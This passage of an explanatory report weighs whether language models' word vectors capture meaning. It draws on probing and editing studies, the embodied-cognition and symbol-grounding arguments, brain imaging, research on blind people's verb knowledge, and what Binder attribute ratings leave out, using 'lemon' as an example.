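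Zhou and colleagues also found a clear case of information that was present but unused. Their vectors encoded how surprising a verb was in a given pattern, and editing this information produced graded changes in the output. Without the edits, however, the vectors did not produce the stronger effect that surprising examples normally have. A successful edit therefore shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that it ordinarily does. Removing the information is a better test of ordinary use, although the output may not change if the model has a second copy elsewhere.

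### The closest test so far

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on the Binder attributes. The closest is *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), which used 360 words that Americans had rated on 32 scales between opposites, such as soft and hard. For each scale, the researchers took the differences between the vectors for the two words in each of ten pairs of opposites, and averaged them to get a direction. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, at just over 0.3 for the weakest scales and over 0.8 for the strongest.

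They then shifted a word along one scale and asked the model about another. For example, they moved "piano" towards "beautiful" and tested whether the model became more likely to answer that it is soft. The answers did shift, most strongly when the two scales had similar directions. The researchers changed only the vectors for the word, not those at the point where the model produces its answer, so they did not simply push the model towards the answer "soft".

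This is good evidence that directions matching human ratings can affect a model's answers. The effects were much smaller in a model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion, and Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute this to the larger model being generally harder to change in this way. Their directions came from pairs of words, though, and a probe trained on ratings might find different ones. The spillover between scales also complicates any test on Binder's attributes. An edit to Pleasant would very likely change answers about happiness, and a researcher would have to decide how much of that change is an error and how much is part of what "pleasant" means.

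### The case that meaning requires experience

A model could carry the information and use it, yet still lack a grasp of the words according to the embodied view of meaning. This view holds that understanding a word partly reactivates the brain systems involved in experiencing what it stands for. Anderson and colleagues give the example of reading "the boy kicked the ball", which should engage systems for seeing bodies, moving the legs and following motion. A high Lower Limb rating for "kick" is then a rough measure of how much one of these systems contributes. A text model can reproduce the rating without having any such system.

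A second argument concerns circularity. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone could look up word after word without ever finding out what any of them referred to. Fernandino and Conant say that a system with information only about how words occur together has the same difficulty, known as the symbol-grounding problem. Binder and colleagues argue that sensory and motor experience solves it by connecting concepts to the outside world and to conscious experience.

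The wording of the questions strengthens this case. For Fearful, raters said how much a thing "makes you feel afraid". They answered from their experience of fear, but a probe could predict all their answers perfectly without feeling any.

Brain imaging gives the embodied view some support even for abstract ideas. *Indirect experiential grounding* compared abstract scientific concepts by the properties participants had listed for them and found matching patterns of brain activity. About 67% of the places with a match also responded during a separate visual task, and 48% during a motor task.

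Activity in sensory and motor areas doesn't show that understanding a word depends on it, because people might understand the word first and picture the thing afterwards. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that much of the evidence is correlational, and that this activity may be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither.

### The case that language carries the knowledge

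The opposing view starts from the fact that people talk about what they experience. They write that thunder is loud, wakes children and frightens dogs, and a reader or a model can learn these regularities from the text. If someone uses "thunder" correctly, draws the right conclusions from it and can explain it to others, it is hard to say what understanding they lack. Not every word has to be connected to experience directly. The picture vectors tested by Utsumi suggest that abstract words may get their connection through related concrete ones.

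Brain imaging also provides some support for this side. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* compared brain responses to the same concepts in sentences, groups of words and pictures. Language models better predicted activity in brain areas that responded more consistently to a concept. The 2025 study reports correlations of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for groups of words. The relationship also appeared, more weakly, in a region that processes images but not language. Language models' vectors therefore seem to partly match how the brain represents concepts, not only how it processes words.

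### What blind people know about visual words

The best evidence for the language-based view comes from people who have been blind from birth. In a 2019 study by Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind and sighted people rated how similar pairs of verbs were. The blind participants' ratings agreed with those of a separate sighted group about as closely as the sighted participants' ratings did. *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling* (Bao and Hasson, 2024) reports correlations with that separate group of 0.93 for the blind participants and 0.91 for the sighted participants on verbs about light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", and of 0.72 and 0.75 on verbs of motion.

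Blind people don't seem to treat visual words as abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes brain-imaging work in which blind adults responded differently to "rainbow", which they cannot perceive, than to "freedom", which nobody can perceive with the senses. Their response to "rainbow" also differed from their response to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

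Blind and sighted people agree less about the colours of manufactured things whose colour serves no purpose than about those of bananas and stop signs, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that when both groups rated how strongly they associate words with each sense, blind people gave higher ratings for touch in every category except animals. A mean rating for Touch therefore depends partly on who the raters are, and a low error shows agreement with one particular population.

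Bao and Hasson used the Binder ratings to look for such differences in the verb judgments. They selected the GloVe coordinates that best reproduced each group's judgments, then tested how well a regression from those coordinates predicted the 65 attributes. For verbs of touch, the coordinates selected for blind people gave better predictions in five of Binder's 14 domains, including Cognition. This is their fairest comparison, since they kept almost the same number of coordinates for each group (60 and 59). They also conclude that blind people associate verbs of motion more with social and cognitive meanings, but for those verbs they kept 57 and 32 coordinates, so the larger set may have contained more information. Their finding about vocal sounds such as "moan" is weaker still, because the coordinates selected for blind people predicted new judgments no better than randomly chosen ones.

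The evidence from blind people shows that someone can learn a great deal about one sense without having it, but not that a system with no senses, such as a text model, could do the same. Blind people can still touch, hear, move and feel afraid, and they learn language from people around them while doing things together. An image encoder, unlike a text model, has something like sight, but it has no touch, taste or feelings.

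Much of the disagreement is about what counts as grasping a word's meaning. If it means using the word correctly and drawing the right conclusions from it, researchers can test a model for it, though the Binder ratings cover only a small part of what such a test would need. If it also means knowing what it is like to see, taste or fear the thing the word names, no prediction error, however low, could settle the question.

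### What a perfect profile of "lemon" leaves out

Suppose a probe predicted all 65 mean ratings for "lemon" without any error. Most of what people know about lemons would still be missing from the profile:

| Topic | What the profile contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | How strongly people associate lemons with a typical colour | That the colour is yellow |
| Taste | How strongly people associate them with a typical taste | That they are sour |
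| Shape | How strongly people associate them with a typical shape | That they are oval with pointed ends |
| Limes | Numbers that are probably close to those for "lime" | That limes are a different citrus fruit, and usually green |
| Use | How helpful lemons are and how much raters have used them | That people squeeze them over fish or make lemonade |
| Other senses of the word | Nothing | That a car that keeps breaking down is a "lemon" |

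The ratings don't specify the lemon's colour or taste because they measure how salient those qualities are, not what they are. Someone who had only the 65 numbers could not reliably tell a lemon from a lime.

The profile also leaves out what follows from a sentence. If someone says "this is a lemon", a listener can conclude that it is a fruit, that it grew on a tree, that it probably has pips and that it is not a lime. Comparing profiles can't supply these conclusions. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that every lemon is a fruit but most fruits are not lemons. It also can't show that a lemon is not a lime, because the two words may have nearly identical profiles.

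The ratings omit these facts, but the model may still encode them. Current language models readily answer that lemons are yellow and sour, and researchers can test whether a model draws the right conclusions from "this is a lemon" by asking it.
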